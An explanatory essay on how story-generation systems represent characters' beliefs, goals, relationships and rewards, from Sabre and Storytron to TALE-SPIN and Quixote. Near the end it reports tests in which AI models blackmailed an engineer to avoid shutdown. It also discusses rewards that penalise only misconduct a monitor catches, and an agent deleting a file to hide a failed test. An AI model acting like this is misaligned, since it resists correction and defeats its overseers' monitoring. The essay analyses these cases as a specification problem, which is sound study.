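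The second study tested anticipation with a text game, a fishing contest against a character called the crook. Each competitor sees what the other does only when they are in the same place. At the end, either may secretly swap the two bags of fish. Under the rules, the crook is willing to swap and believes that the player is not. Without the rule about the crook's belief, players could have reasoned endlessly about what the crook expected them to expect.

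Of 100 people, 82 gave usable results. Winning required the player to anticipate something the crook would do, and 28 won. Another 11 lost but reported that the crook had a different number of fish from what they had seen him collect. A further 24 said he had done things they hadn't seen, but only when asked to pick his actions from a list. Shirvani and colleagues count all 63 as having anticipated him. Without the 24 who needed the list, the count is 39, just under half of the 82. The players then saw what the crook had really done, which always included an action based on what he expected them to do, and 72 of the 82 said it made sense. So people readily accept anticipation in a character, but fewer use it unprompted.

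### Other ways to represent belief

Sabre's characters can have nested beliefs but are never unsure. Other planners make different compromises.

| Planner | Beliefs about beliefs | Can a character be unsure? | Can an attempt fail through a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabre | To any depth | No | Only if the author writes failure into the action |
| IMPRACTical | One shared set | No | No |
| HeadSpace | None | Yes | Yes |
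| Belief by compilation | None | Yes | Yes |
| Ostari | To any depth | Yes | Only if the author writes failure into the action |

The planner IMPRACTical gives each character its own beliefs. It also has a "popular belief", which every character assumes all the others hold. In *Incorporating Global and Local Knowledge in Intentional Narrative Planning*, Teutenberg and Porteous (2015) used the planner to generate a version of *Romeo and Juliet* for an author who wanted both lovers to die. Juliet wants to marry Romeo, and she feigns death so that her guardian will mourn her and no longer have a say in the marriage. Romeo doesn't know she is pretending, so he believes she is dead. He grieves, decides to die, and kills himself. Juliet wakes, grieves and does the same. Neither wanted to die at the start, and Romeo would have had no reason to without his false belief.

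Their *Othello* depends on one character creating another's goal. Iago wants Othello to kill Desdemona, so he has Emilia plant a handkerchief on Cassio. Othello concludes that Desdemona is unfaithful and kills her. He also kills Cassio, which is one of the author's goals but serves none of Iago's.

Representing Juliet's faked death takes two facts, one that she isn't alive and another that she is feigning. Every other action that depends on whether someone is alive then has to allow for the pretence. Eger and Martens (2017), in *Character Beliefs in Story Generation*, point out that this becomes unmanageable when a story has several ways of faking the same thing.

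In IMPRACTical, a character acts only if the action is possible and the character believes it is. HeadSpace requires only the belief. Thorne and Young, in *Generating Stories that Include Failed Actions by Modeling False Character Beliefs*, call an action *executable* if its preconditions hold and *apparently executable* if the character believes they hold. Characters may attempt any apparently executable action. If the action isn't executable, the attempt changes nothing in the world, but the character learns that it failed.

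In an example from Sanghrajka and colleagues, a bartender called Teddy tries to pour a drink from a bottle that he wrongly believes has something in it. When the pouring fails, Teddy becomes unsure of everything it required, including whether he is holding the bottle. He looks, confirms that he is, checks the bottle, finds it empty and fetches another. The researchers admit that a better rule would narrow down the likely cause of the failure. Their planner, HeadSpace, also doesn't require a motive for each action, so it can explain why Teddy thought he could pour but not why he wanted to.

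*Using Domain Compilation to Add Belief to Narrative Planners* (Christensen, Nelson and Cardona-Rivera, 2020) handles both goals and beliefs without a new planner. Its program rewrites the planning problem, much as Haslum did for intention, and Glaive solves the result. Each fact becomes three: the fact itself, a character's belief that it is true, and a character's belief that it is false. A character with neither belief is undecided. Each action with a consenting character is split into a successful and a failed version, and the character must believe that the preconditions of either version hold. In one of the stories, a villain tries to use an artifact without the knowledge it requires, which an all-knowing villain would not do. The failure alerts the hero, who steals the artifact and uses it against the villain.

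Ostari, a system by Eger and Martens, represents uncertainty as a set of possible worlds. A character believes a fact only if it holds in every world the character considers possible. In their detective story, Moriarty secretly takes a pistol, and the only other suspect is Watson. Sherlock now considers two worlds possible, one for each suspect. Watson knows he didn't take it, so he can work out that Moriarty did.

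Eger and Martens then asked for a story in which Moriarty believes that Sherlock believes Watson is the murderer. The program had her kill the victim and hide the pistol in Watson's shed. In the last step, which happens only in her mind, she suspects that Sherlock has found the pistol. At the end she thinks she has framed Watson, but Sherlock still considers both suspects possible. The program searched only for a story that met the author's condition and didn't check that Moriarty had a motive.

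Finding this story took less than a minute, but requiring one more step raised the time to several minutes. Ware and Siler report that Ostari ran out of memory on the smallest problem in a set about lovers, which researchers had designed for inferring beliefs and intentions from actions. The logic can also leave a character with no world he considers possible. Luke Skywalker believes that his father is dead and that Darth Vader is alive. If he adds the belief that Vader is his father, no possible world fits all three beliefs, so the author has to make him doubt his father's death first.

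*An Answer Set Encoding for Narrative Planning with Theory of Mind* (Siler and Ware, 2025) keeps nearly all of Sabre's definitions but changes the search method. It states the definitions as about 115 logical rules and gives them to a general-purpose solver. This makes the definitions easy to change, but the search is usually much slower. Raiders took 1,607 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for Sabre on the same machine, and the solver couldn't handle the medicine game.

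They also replaced the fifth condition with a test that takes less computation. Under this test, the first action is necessary only if the character would end up worse off by skipping it and everything that then became impossible. In Tom's roundabout plan, skipping the first walk to the market makes the walk home impossible too, but he still gets the medicine, so the first walk is unnecessary under this test as well.

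The new version also lets an author leave parts of the initial state open for the solver to fill in. In a prison story that could end with the police catching the hero with contraband, the solver started him in front of the police with a smuggled weapon in his hands, so the story ended after one action.

### Hard cases for the definition

Sabre treats "she doesn't believe it" as the same thing as "she believes it is false". If the merchant doesn't believe that Tom has a coin, she must be certain that he has none. Ware and Siler accept that murder mysteries may need more than this. A Sabre detective is always sure who did it, even if he is sometimes wrong. Questioning a witness could only tell him what he already believes, so he might question someone to get a confession but not to learn anything.

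Bratman's video-game player, who tries for both targets to raise his chance of hitting one, is a problem for the same reason. Sabre represents only definite outcomes. If the player were certain of hitting the first target, he would not need the second attempt, and the fifth condition would remove it.

Another assumption is that characters start out knowing the truth unless the author says otherwise. If the author forgot to specify the merchant's false belief about Tom's coin, the merchant would know the truth and have a reason to take the medicine to Tom's door. To keep a secret from a character, the author has to give that character a specific false belief. The assumption also has odd effects on theory of mind. Hawkins starts with no mistaken beliefs, so he also knows exactly where Silver is wrong, while Silver assumes that Hawkins agrees with him.

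This isn't an unreasonable first guess about an agent. Dennett's observer also begins with the beliefs the agent ought to have in its situation. But it is a bad guess about Jack, and an observer who never revises it will conclude that he wants to be arrested.

The third condition, that the character expects to be better off, is the weakest as an account of reasons, because any expected gain satisfies it, however small and whatever else might happen. One coin is a sufficient reason for the bandit to kill Tom, even if she could get the coin by robbing him. She could also rob him in front of the guard, because she needs only one plan that ends well for her and can ignore the chance that the guard attacks. A character may likewise rely on any action that someone else could have a reason to take, whether or not that person would take it.

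Avoiding a loss, however, doesn't count as a reason. If the merchant sees the bandit coming and runs, she has as many coins as before, so running is unexplained. Shirvani and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in 2018, when their characters stopped planning once they reached their goals and did nothing to protect what they had gained. Ware and Siler acknowledge that believable behaviour involves more than seeking higher utility, and have worked on adding personality and emotion; fear, for example, would give the merchant a reason to run.

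## Relationships, personality and emotion as sources of goals

Sabre's merchant wants coins because an author wrote a rule that gives her that goal, and nothing that happens to her can change the rule. Fixed rules are manageable in a story about four people and a bottle of medicine, but when a story is about friendships and grudges, what characters want depends on how they currently feel about each other, and no author could list every case in advance. Some systems therefore calculate a character's goals from relationships, personality and mood.

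### Crawford's formulas

The game designer Chris Crawford made an early attempt with Gossip, a 1983 game he developed at Atari, in which the player phones the members of a group and tells them how much they like or dislike somebody else. Crawford gives the game's principle in *End of An Era*, an essay on his website Erasmatazz: "people like people who like people they like." He later built the Erasmatron, a tool for writing storyworlds, and its successor, Storytron, whose editor is SWAT (Storyworld Authoring Tool).

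A Storytron author works mainly on verbs. Storytron's tutorial *Engine Cycle Overview* explains that each verb has roles for the characters who might respond to it, and each role has options. Someone who has just been punched can punch back or run away. Every option has a formula that calculates the character's *inclination* towards it, and the character takes the option with the highest inclination. This action becomes a new event, and the cycle starts again.

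The formulas use numbers between −1 and +1, where 0 is average. Each character has traits such as honesty, an estimate of each trait in everyone else, a level of confidence in that estimate, and a number for how much they want people to think they have the trait. In an example from Storytron's *More About Attributes*, Carmina learns that her friend Florence has told her a fib. Carmina lowers her estimate of Florence's honesty in any case, but how angry she gets depends on how much she values honesty. Characters also estimate how others want to be seen, so a character looking for an insult can pick the trait that the victim seems most sensitive about.

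Relationships consist largely of these estimates. In Siboot, one of Crawford's storyworlds, trusting people means having a high estimate of their honesty. Similarly, Erasmatazz's *The Universal Personality Model* treats a high estimate of someone's goodness as affection. This saves the author a lot of work, but a character can't love someone it knows to be bad unless the author adds a separate number for affection.

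Storytron's *All You Need is Blend (part 1)* works through a formula for a family drama. A ne'er-do-well is in trouble and begs his relatives for help. One of them is his cousin, which counts as a kinship of +0.5, but dislikes him, which counts as an affection of −0.5. The inclination to help is a weighted average, which comes to

inclination = (1 + *b*)/2 × kinship + (1 − *b*)/2 × affection

where the author chooses the bias *b* to make one or the other matter more.

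| Bias | Calculation | Inclination to help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) | 0.0 |
| +0.2, in favour of kinship | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.5) | +0.1 |
| −0.6, in favour of affection | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) | −0.3 |

If the inclination to refuse is 0.05, he gets help only in the second case. The program never records that the cousin wants him to be safe. When he begs, it calculates the cousin's wish to help, and it doesn't use the result after the cousin has chosen.

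Moods work in the same way but change faster. In Storytron's *Scripting Basics*, the inclination to punch back equals the character's current anger. Storytron's *All You Need Is Blend (part 2)* has a formula for the inclination to plot revenge that combines anger with personality. The angrier the character is, the further the inclination moves from the minimum, −1, towards the character's level of insanity. At an anger of 0.8 it moves nine-tenths of the way, so Jack the Ripper, whose insanity is 0.9, has an inclination of 0.71, while someone fairly sane, at −0.25, has one of about −0.32.

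Every one of these calculations goes into a log, so an author can trace exactly why a character did something.

### What Crawford thought was missing

In *Not Quite the End*, published on Erasmatazz at Christmas 2017, Crawford wrote that in 26 years of work on interactive storytelling he had never made a storyworld he was willing to release. The program could calculate a character's decision, but the text describing it soon became repetitive, and play felt mechanical. In Siboot, players could interact with the other characters only about the contest they were all in, which left little to build a relationship on. The worst problem, he thought, was making a great many small steps, none of them decisive, add up to a story, and he had no solution to it.

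Earlier that year he had tried to add some colour with *encounters*, short handwritten scenes in which the player meets a character, picks a response and gets a reaction. Just over a hundred people downloaded the editor, and one of them submitted an encounter.

Emily Short, who writes interactive fiction, pointed out in her review *Chris Crawford's Encounter Editor* (emshort.blog, 2017) that the editor's manual had separate scales for goodness and honesty but never explained what goodness was. She would probably have taken it to mean something like empathy. Another writer might have read it differently, and the same character would then have acted on different motives depending on who wrote the scene.

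In the comments, Crawford gave the example of Joe, who is courting Mary with flowers. If each bunch adds one point to her affection on a scale of 0 to 100, Joe only has to keep bringing flowers. Crawford proposed smaller steps and numbers that can't go beyond their limits. Short didn't think smaller steps would help. She had run into the same problem with Versu, a system she had worked on, where players could compliment a character until it fell for them. A waiting period between compliments stopped this but didn't produce good drama. She wanted characters who could tell one sincere compliment from a barrage of flattery, which requires them to remember more than a running total.

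Crawford later finished a storyworld that he considers a success, *Le Morte d'Arthur*, though few people played it. In Erasmatazz's *First Draft* (2026), he proposes using handwritten scenes as the outer layer and Storytron's machinery for the conversations inside them.

### Prom Week

Comme il Faut, a system for simulating social life, does keep a detailed history. In *Social Story Worlds With Comme il Faut*, McCoy, Treanor and colleagues (2014) describe the system and Prom Week, the game they built on it, which follows 18 students through the week before their high-school prom. The player chooses who does what to whom in order to reach goals such as getting Zack a date. The level sets these goals, and Zack need not share them. The characters' desires determine which moves the player can choose, although players can spend points to make someone act out of character.

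The program keeps track of:

- permanent traits, such as "oblivious" or "witty";
- temporary statuses, such as "popular" or "has a crush on";
- whether two characters are friends, enemies or dating;
- scores for how each character feels about each other one, including a romance score;
- past events, with labels such as "mean" or "embarrassing";
- shared culture, such as the fact that scientific calculators are lame, and who likes them anyway.

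Each *influence rule* pairs a condition on these facts with a weight. A character's *volition* to do something with someone is the sum of the weights of all the relevant rules whose conditions hold:

V = Σ *w*ᵢ, over every relevant rule *i* that is true now

Prom Week has more than 5,000 such rules. Some depend on the order of events. If Ann is mean to Bob and Carl is then mean to Ann, Bob becomes keener to make friends with Carl.

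In McCoy and colleagues' main example, Simon has a crush on his friend Naomi. She once asked him for help with her homework, and he mistook the request for a romantic advance. The history records this mistake as embarrassing. McCoy and colleagues don't give the weights, so the numbers here are invented to show how the sum works.

| Rule | Simon's volition to ask Naomi out |
|---|---|
| He has a crush on her | +5 |
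| His romance score towards her is high | +3 |
| He recently did something embarrassing | −4 |
| He is oblivious | +3 |
| Total | +7 |

If talking to Naomi about calculators scores 4, Simon would rather ask her out. If his crush wore off and nothing else changed, the score for asking her out would fall to 2, and he would rather talk about calculators. The program recalculates these scores after every exchange, so it never stores dating Naomi as a goal for Simon.

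Naomi's answer comes from a similar sum. Their friendship might add 2. Her low romance score towards him might subtract 4, her being popular when he isn't might subtract 3, and his embarrassing behaviour might subtract 2. The total is −7, so she turns him down. The program then looks for a version of the scene that fits the circumstances, and because they are friends, she lets him down gently.

Sabre could explain why Simon asks her out only if he wrongly expected her to say yes, since a refusal leaves him no better off. In Comme il Faut, he can ask without expecting anything. His volition is a score for asking her out, and the program doesn't check what asking will lead to. That works for a teenager with a crush, but it would be a poor way to represent someone with a plan.

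McCoy and colleagues analysed records of play from the three months after the game's release in February 2012. In 263 complete playthroughs of Simon's story, no two players made the same sequence of moves. Players reached an average of 2.32 of the story's five goals, and only one playthrough made no progress towards any. At the start, players had at least 100 possible moves but between them tried only 11. The researchers interpret this as a sign that players were pursuing goals rather than clicking at random.

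The uniqueness is less impressive than it sounds, because with about 100 moves on offer each turn, even random players would rarely repeat one another. The study didn't compare the goal totals with those from random play. None of these measures shows whether players understood why the characters wanted what they wanted. McCoy and colleagues leave a more rigorous evaluation to future work. A reviewer for The A.V. Club complained that the game announced that a character was depressed without making clear what difference it made.

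### Roles and rumours

In Comme il Faut, most norms are weights in the sum. *Versu* (Evans and Short, 2014) instead represents them through *social practices*, the recurring situations at the center of its design, which offer each participant things to do. At a dinner party, for example, the host has a reason to offer soup and the guests have a reason to praise it, whatever they think of each other. Evans had argued that Façade's characters needed more independence, and in Versu the practice never controls the characters directly. They choose according to their own desires, so a guest who wants to humiliate the host can insult the soup.

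A role can therefore give a character a reason to act that has little to do with its personality. The host's reason to offer soup ends with the party, and the same person may be a guest tomorrow. Someone who watched only the party could easily mistake the host's duties for generosity.

Kybartas, Verbrugge and Lessard (2020) note in *Tension Space Analysis for Emergent Narrative* that Prom Week and Versu both took a great deal of writing, and that it was hard to convey to players how the characters made their decisions.

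In Comme il Faut, every character also learns of every event immediately, which rules out most gossip. Talk of the Town, a simulation of a small American town by James Ryan and colleagues, is mainly about how information spreads. Its characters form beliefs about one another from what they see and what others tell them. They also forget, misremember and lie. In Sabre an author usually plants a false belief, whereas in Talk of the Town one can start with a faulty memory and spread from character to character. If a character's feelings about people depend on such beliefs, a rumour can change the character's goals even when nothing has happened to the person it is about.

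### Weighted goals and models of other people

The interactive drama system Thespian gives each character several goals. Kybartas and colleagues explain that a character's personality is defined by how much weight it gives each goal. Thespian builds on PsychSim, a program for simulating social behaviour in which each character also has a model of the others, including their goals and their models of that character. An author can set the goals by hand or have Thespian fit them to written scripts.

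School bullying, one of PsychSim's test cases, shows how the two parts work together. Suppose a bully wants his classmates to laugh, with weight 3, and wants to avoid punishment, with weight 5. If he thinks the teacher will punish him with probability *p*, teasing the victim is worth

3 × 1 − 5 × *p*

to him. With a teacher he considers lenient (*p* = 0.2), teasing is worth 2, so he does it. With one he considers strict (*p* = 0.8), it is worth −1, so he doesn't. (These numbers are also invented.) He wants the same things in both cases, and a new teacher is enough to change his behaviour.

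A character like this can weigh risks, which Sabre's bandit can't.

### Emotion as a judgement about goals

Thespian's weights stay fixed while the character's circumstances change. *Appraisal* theories of emotion describe a way for events to change what a character cares about now. In these theories, an emotion comes from judging how an event affects what one wants. Most programs use the version that the psychologists Ortony, Clore and Collins published in 1988. In it, an event that serves a goal causes joy, and one that harms it causes distress. The prospect of such events causes hope or fear, and harm that is someone else's fault causes anger.

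FAtiMA, an architecture for emotional characters, grew out of FearNot!, a program that teaches children about bullying by letting them try ways for a victim to cope. McCoy and colleagues describe its emotions as evaluations of the world that affect goals and are affected by them. A victim whose goal is to be left alone feels distress when the bully pushes him. He may think of pushing back, but a strong enough fear of the consequences may lead him to give up that idea and adopt a new goal of looking for a friend.

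Appraisal could also give Sabre's merchant the fear she lacks when the bandit approaches, since she can see that the bandit has a plan that would cost her money. *Personality and Emotion for Virtual Characters in Strong-Story Narrative Planning* (Shirvani, 2021) adds emotion and personality to central planners. Personality affects which of several workable plans a character prefers. If two bandits want Tom's coin, one could then rob him and the other could kill him.

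In experiments, readers recognised characters' personalities from their consistent behaviour and found characters more believable when the planner used both emotion and personality than when it lacked either. A planner with only goals can generate a character who acts sensibly in every scene but seems like a different person from one scene to the next.

### Four reasons to help a cousin

Suppose the cousin in Crawford's family drama pays the ne'er-do-well's debts. Any of four things could explain this, and each predicts different behaviour later.

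| Why the cousin pays | Where a system would store it | When the cousin would stop helping |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting goal: the cousin wants him out of debt | A utility function, as in Sabre | When he is out of debt |
| A relationship: the cousin is fond of him | Storytron's estimates; Comme il Faut's scores | When the fondness goes, though until then any new trouble creates a new goal |
| A passing impulse: he looked so miserable | A mood or a temporary status | By the next day, perhaps, even if he is still in debt |
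| A norm: in this family one doesn't refuse | A weighted rule, a precondition, or a role in a practice | When the cousin no longer thinks the family expects it |

In one sense, a single utility function can easily express all four, because it can depend on anything in the state. An author can add fondness, mood, family roles and the history of past favours to the state, then assign a number to every possible situation. This works even for norms that seem to be about procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes Thibaut and Kelley's example of two people who repeatedly have to settle on one of two outcomes, where each prefers a different one. They agree to take turns to avoid the threats and promises. A utility function can represent this agreement if the state includes whose turn it is, but not if it depends only on today's outcome. Putting everything on one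 scale also helps in practice, because it forces the author to decide on trade-offs, such as how much punishment a laugh is worth.

A function with access to everything can fit any behaviour, and it tends to give characters the wrong reasons. If it treats the cousin's pity as something unpleasant to remove, paying the debts makes sense, and so does ignoring the phone. But someone who pities a relative wants the relative to be better off. Likewise, if fondness is just another entry in the state, a cousin who finds it expensive has a reason to try to become less fond of the relative.

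An author can avoid this by using feelings to set the weights without counting them as outcomes. The cousin then judges each outcome by how fond of him they are now. But this replaces the single utility function with a rule that produces a new one whenever the cousin's feelings change, which is much closer to what Storytron and Comme il Faut do.

Norms raise a different problem, because other considerations can outweigh a numeric penalty for breaking one. McCoy and colleagues let authors write a norm as either a precondition or a weight. If a precondition rules out alliances between generals on opposing sides, no amount of mutual respect will make them allies, whereas a negative weight only makes an alliance unlikely. Expressing a prohibition as a utility can be awkward, as it is for the merchant in Sabre. Her utility is 0 if she is a criminal, which keeps her honest. But if she ever did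 commit a crime, nothing could raise her utility while she remained a criminal, so she would have no reason even to sell medicine.

Adding these values together also hides conflict. The cousin with a kinship of +0.5 and an affection of −0.5 had an inclination of 0.0, the same as a stranger with no kinship or feelings either way. But the cousin is torn rather than indifferent, and a little flattery or one more insult could matter a great deal. Kybartas and colleagues avoid this by giving each character several *ideal worlds*, such as one for family and another for politics. Each specifies how the world should be, or that a particular fact doesn't matter, and much of the drama comes from ideals that can't all be satisfied.

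The cousin still has to pay or refuse, so something has to combine the considerations, as a single function does. The total is enough for choosing an action, but predicting what the cousin will do after a quarrel, or once the debts are paid, requires the separate terms.

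## Specifying goals by rules, numbers and stories

Someone has to write down a character's reasons correctly, whether as a rule, a utility function or a weighted sum. Authors tend to discover their mistakes when a character does something absurd. The most famous examples come from TALE-SPIN, which James Meehan wrote as a graduate student at Yale in 1975 and 1976.

### Mis-spun tales

TALE-SPIN's characters have a few basic problems, such as hunger and thirst, and each problem produces a goal. A hungry bear's goal is to not be hungry, so it picks a food, say honey, and tries to get some. If it doesn't know where any honey is, it tries to get someone to tell it, by asking, bargaining or threatening. Each method has preconditions; for instance, a character won't threaten someone it likes a lot.

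When a rule was missing, the program kept running without it. Meehan called the results "mis-spun tales". Wardrip-Fruin (2008) traces three of them to their causes in *EP 5.2*.

| What happens in the tale | What was wrong | Meehan's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Bear asks Irving Bird where to find honey, and Irving will tell him in return for a worm. Joe asks where to find a worm, and Irving will tell him that in return for a worm, and so on forever | Joe had no record of goals he already had or had failed to reach | The program keeps failed goals, with the reasons for failure, and checks them before adding a new one |
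| Henry Ant slips into a river beside his good friend Bill Bird, can't call for help, and drowns | Characters knew that someone was nearby only if that character spoke | Characters notice when someone arrives or moves |
| Henry slips in again, Bill rescues him, and "Gravity drowned" | Gravity was a character that grasped Henry and moved both of them into the river, and it had no friend to pull it out | Gravity pushes Henry and stays out of the river |

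The faults in these tales are in the program's model of the world or, in Joe's case, in its record of his own attempts, not in the characters' goals. Joe should want honey, and Bill would have wanted to save Henry if he had noticed him.

In *The Story of Meehan’s Tale-Spin* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2006), Meehan recalls that the most interesting part of working on Tale-Spin was adding a rule without being able to predict how it would interact with the others. The result was sometimes a happy surprise and sometimes a mis-spun tale. Other methods have the same trouble. *Off the Beaten Plot*, a 2026 survey by Montfort and Kusnick, mentions similar nonsense from MINSTREL (1993), which builds stories by adapting fragments of old ones.

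A reader's comment on Meehan's recollections describes a nastier case, from a later reimplementation of TALE-SPIN. The police arrived at a family's house and demanded to know where some drugs were hidden. One of their methods for getting information was to beat people up, and it had no precondition that the victim be likely to know anything. Nobody in the family knew where the drugs were, so the police beat all of them.

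The obvious fix is to add the precondition. This would spare the people who know nothing, but the police would still beat anyone they thought did know. Their model of the world would be corrected, but their goals would still be faulty because they place value on getting information and no negative value on beating someone.

We can tell the two kinds of fault apart by imagining the same character with perfect information. Bill Bird would save Henry, but the police would just become more efficient. When better information makes a character's bad behaviour more effective, the goal needs changing. Similarly, an AI agent might delete the wrong file by mistake, or delete a file to hide a failed test. The same file may be missing in both cases, but a better map of the directory would prevent only the mistake.

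### The merchant's utility as a specification

In Sabre's medicine game, the merchant's utility is 0 if she is a criminal and otherwise equals the number of coins she has. A specification could hardly be much shorter and still include both a goal and a prohibition.

The rule excludes crime no matter how many coins she would gain. She can't have fewer than zero coins, so a plan that ends with her as a criminal can never leave her better off. The rule applies even if nobody sees her, because being a criminal is a fact about the storyworld and doesn't depend on what the guard believes. The one exception is a crime that she doesn't realise is one, because Sabre evaluates her plans in the state she believes in.

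It permits anything else that earns her money. She would sell a sword to someone she knew was about to murder a customer, as long as the game didn't count the sale as a crime. She has no reason to warn the customer unless doing so would earn her a coin. And if she has no money and no prospect of any, committing a crime leaves her no worse off. Sabre still wouldn't have her commit one, because its characters act only when they have something to gain, but a program that chose at random among equally good actions might.

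Small changes to the wording would ruin it. Suppose the merchant has one coin and could rob a traveller who is carrying three. (The numbers and the alternative versions are invented.)

| Version of the rule | Utility now | Utility after the robbery | Does she have a reason to rob? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 if she is a criminal; otherwise her coins | 1 | 0 | No |
| Her coins | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Her coins, minus 2 if she is a criminal | 1 | 2 | Yes |
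| Her coins if she has any; otherwise 0 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 0 if the guard believes she is a criminal; otherwise her coins | 1 | 4 if the guard doesn't find out, 0 if he does | Yes, out of his sight |

The third version penalises crime, but the coins from a rich enough victim outweigh the penalty. The fourth results when an author puts the coins first in the list of cases and crime last, since Sabre uses the first case that applies. The last version is the most relevant to AI agents. A developer who penalises an agent only for the misconduct that a monitor catches has written this version, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the monitor.

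Replacing the 0 in the original rule with a penalty of 100 coins would give a criminal merchant a reason to return to honest work. If she had four coins, her utility would be −96, and selling the medicine would raise it to −95. But robbing another traveller of three coins would raise it to −93, because the penalty applies only once. Subtracting 100 for *each* crime would fix that, but she would still have a reason to rob anyone carrying more than 100 coins.

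Sabre applies the rule exactly as written, so an author can work all this out by hand. If the rule were instead used as a reward to train the merchant, it would have the same loopholes, but closing them would not guarantee that the trained agent cared about coins and crime in the intended way.

### Who writes the rules

The merchant's rule takes one line, but a whole storyworld needs many more and has to support more than one interesting story. Kelly, Calderwood and colleagues (2023), in *There and Back Again*, borrow two terms from Garbe for the difficulties this causes. Authors hit a *complexity ceiling* when the system becomes too complicated for them to work out how to add anything. They hit an *authoring wall* when there is too much to write, and Crawford seems to have had both problems.

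Kelly and colleagues' program, Decompose, gives GPT-4 a short story and one worked example, and prompts it to write a formal storyworld with characters, actions, intentions and an author goal. Decompose then passes the storyworld to the planner Glaive. If Glaive can't read it or can't find a story, GPT-4 is given the error message, or some advice about common problems, and tries once more. The idea of extracting rules from prose is older. *Domain Authoring Assistant for Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2019), for example, used a rule-based parser to extract preconditions and effects from ordinary descriptions.

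They tried this on very simple children's stories and on amateur fiction from Reddit. Without the second attempt, Glaive could read 57% of the storyworlds and found a story in 21%. With it, the figures rose to 77% and 34%. GPT-3.5, an earlier model, never produced a storyworld that Glaive could read. Models have improved a lot since 2023, so these percentages are out of date, but the mistakes in the storyworlds that worked are still instructive.

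In Kelly and colleagues' example, a boy called Tom finds a pretty stone in the forest and surprises his friend Sue with it. GPT-4 wrote an author goal in which Tom has given Sue the stone and both are happy. In Glaive's story, Sue finds the stone, then Tom finds it, plays with it and gives it to Sue, who plays with it.

The two children can find the same stone because the finding action has no precondition about where the stone is or whether somebody already has it. So Tom's surprise gift is a stone that Sue found first. GPT-4 also wrote an action that lets any character make any other character happy, as long as the other one isn't happy yet. Glaive happened not to use it here, but the action would have achieved most of the author goal without any stone.

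These are the same mistakes TALE-SPIN made. Glaive's check can't catch them because it tests whether a story exists under the given rules and has no information about what the rules should have been. A person who reads the finished plan can see the problem at once.

Kelly and colleagues found a different fault in several storyworlds. For each event in the original story, GPT-4 had invented a fact to mark that the event had happened, then listed all those facts in the author goal. The only story Glaive could find was the one GPT-4 had started from. A goal that lists every step leaves a planner nothing to work out and provides no guidance if a step turns out to be impossible.

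Tools such as Elsewise leave the rules in ordinary language, so the writer doesn't have to define formal actions. This makes errors harder to diagnose than in the case of the two stones, where anyone could look up the precondition and find that it was missing.

### Stories as the specification

People who can't write a utility function can usually tell a story about how something should go. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) describes Quixote, a system that turns such stories into a reward for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

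Researchers at Georgia Tech give the example of a robot that has to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. If only speed counts, its best plan may well be to rob the pharmacy and run off with the medicine. But when people describe a trip to the pharmacy, they tend to mention waiting in line and paying. If those steps earn rewards too, the robot has a reason to take them.

Quixote gets from the stories to the reward in several steps:

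1. People recruited online each write a short account of the same task.
2. The program groups sentences with similar meanings into *events*, throws out sentences that fit no group, and learns the orders in which events can occur. This gives it a cleaned-up set of plots.
3. It matches events to the actions available in the agent's world. It represents each sentence and each action's label as a list of numbers that reflects the meanings of the words, and measures how closely they point in the same direction. For an event with sentences *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ and an action *A*, the similarity is (1/*n*) Σ cos(*e*ᵢ, *A*). Events with no sufficiently similar action drop out.
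4. It arranges the plots in a tree, in which every path from the root to a tip is one acceptable way for the task to go.
5. The agent earns a reward whenever it does something that moves it along a branch, and the reward is larger if the action matches the event closely.

The tree also stops the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. If entering the pharmacy always earned a reward, the agent could walk in and out forever. In Quixote, the agent's position in the tree is part of the state, so once it has entered the pharmacy, only the next event earns more reward.

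Harrison and Riedl tested Quixote on a simulated bank robbery with a robber called John, a teller called Sally, the police, and 97 possible actions. They first tried two simple rewards without any stories. When the reward was for reaching any ending, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he had taken anything. When the reward was for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and walked out, without dealing with Sally or anyone else. Both solutions satisfied the rewards as written, but neither resembled any of the robberies that people had described.

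*Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison's more ambitious paper, suggests that an AI that understands stories could learn a culture's unstated values. They argue that values have to be learned because programmers can't list every harmful thing an agent might do.

The bank robbery example is a problem for this argument. When Quixote works there, John learns to rob a bank the way people expect, so the stories have taught him a convention. On a trip to the pharmacy, following convention mostly coincides with behaving decently, but someone has to choose a task and storytellers for which this is true. Georgia Tech describes Quixote as rewarding an agent for acting like the protagonist, which raises the same problem when the protagonist is a bank robber.

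Another difficulty is that storytellers leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. Harrison and Riedl recognize this, and see it as an advantage of reinforcement learning that the agent can fill the gaps by finding the most efficient route from one event to the next. But nobody telling a story about a pharmacy mentions that you shouldn't push other customers over on your way to the counter. If pushing is quicker, a reward built only from the events people mention won't discourage it.

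What counts as an acceptable robbery also depends heavily on the similarity threshold in the matching step, a number that has nothing to do with anyone's values. The robbery stories gave Quixote 2,936 plots at a threshold of 0.6, 52 at 0.7 and only 3 at 0.8.

Nahian, Frazier, Riedl and Harrison (2020), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, used stories that deliberately include bad behaviour. In the American children's comic strip *Goofus and Gallant*, Gallant does the right thing and Goofus does the wrong one, so the behaviour is already labelled. They trained models to classify descriptions of behaviour as normal or not, then tested them on unrelated material. Unlike Quixote's tree, such a classifier can flag bad behaviour that storytellers never considered, like pushing people over. But it only classifies descriptions, so an agent that uses it still needs some reason to act on the results.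 Its classifications also reflect the manners of one children's magazine.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests in which language models, acting as agents in invented companies, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one example, Anthropic's own model, Claude, was instructed to serve American interests. It reasoned that it couldn't do so after being shut down, and that the engineer's affair gave it leverage. Its model of the situation was accurate, and better information would only have made it blackmail more effectively, as with the police once their missing precondition was repaired.

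*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this out. Researchers there first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faces a similar temptation and resists it, but the model hardly improved. They then produced new examples in which the assistant resists and also reasons about why it shouldn't give in. To get these, they gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions about honesty, openness and deferring to people, and removed the instructions before training.

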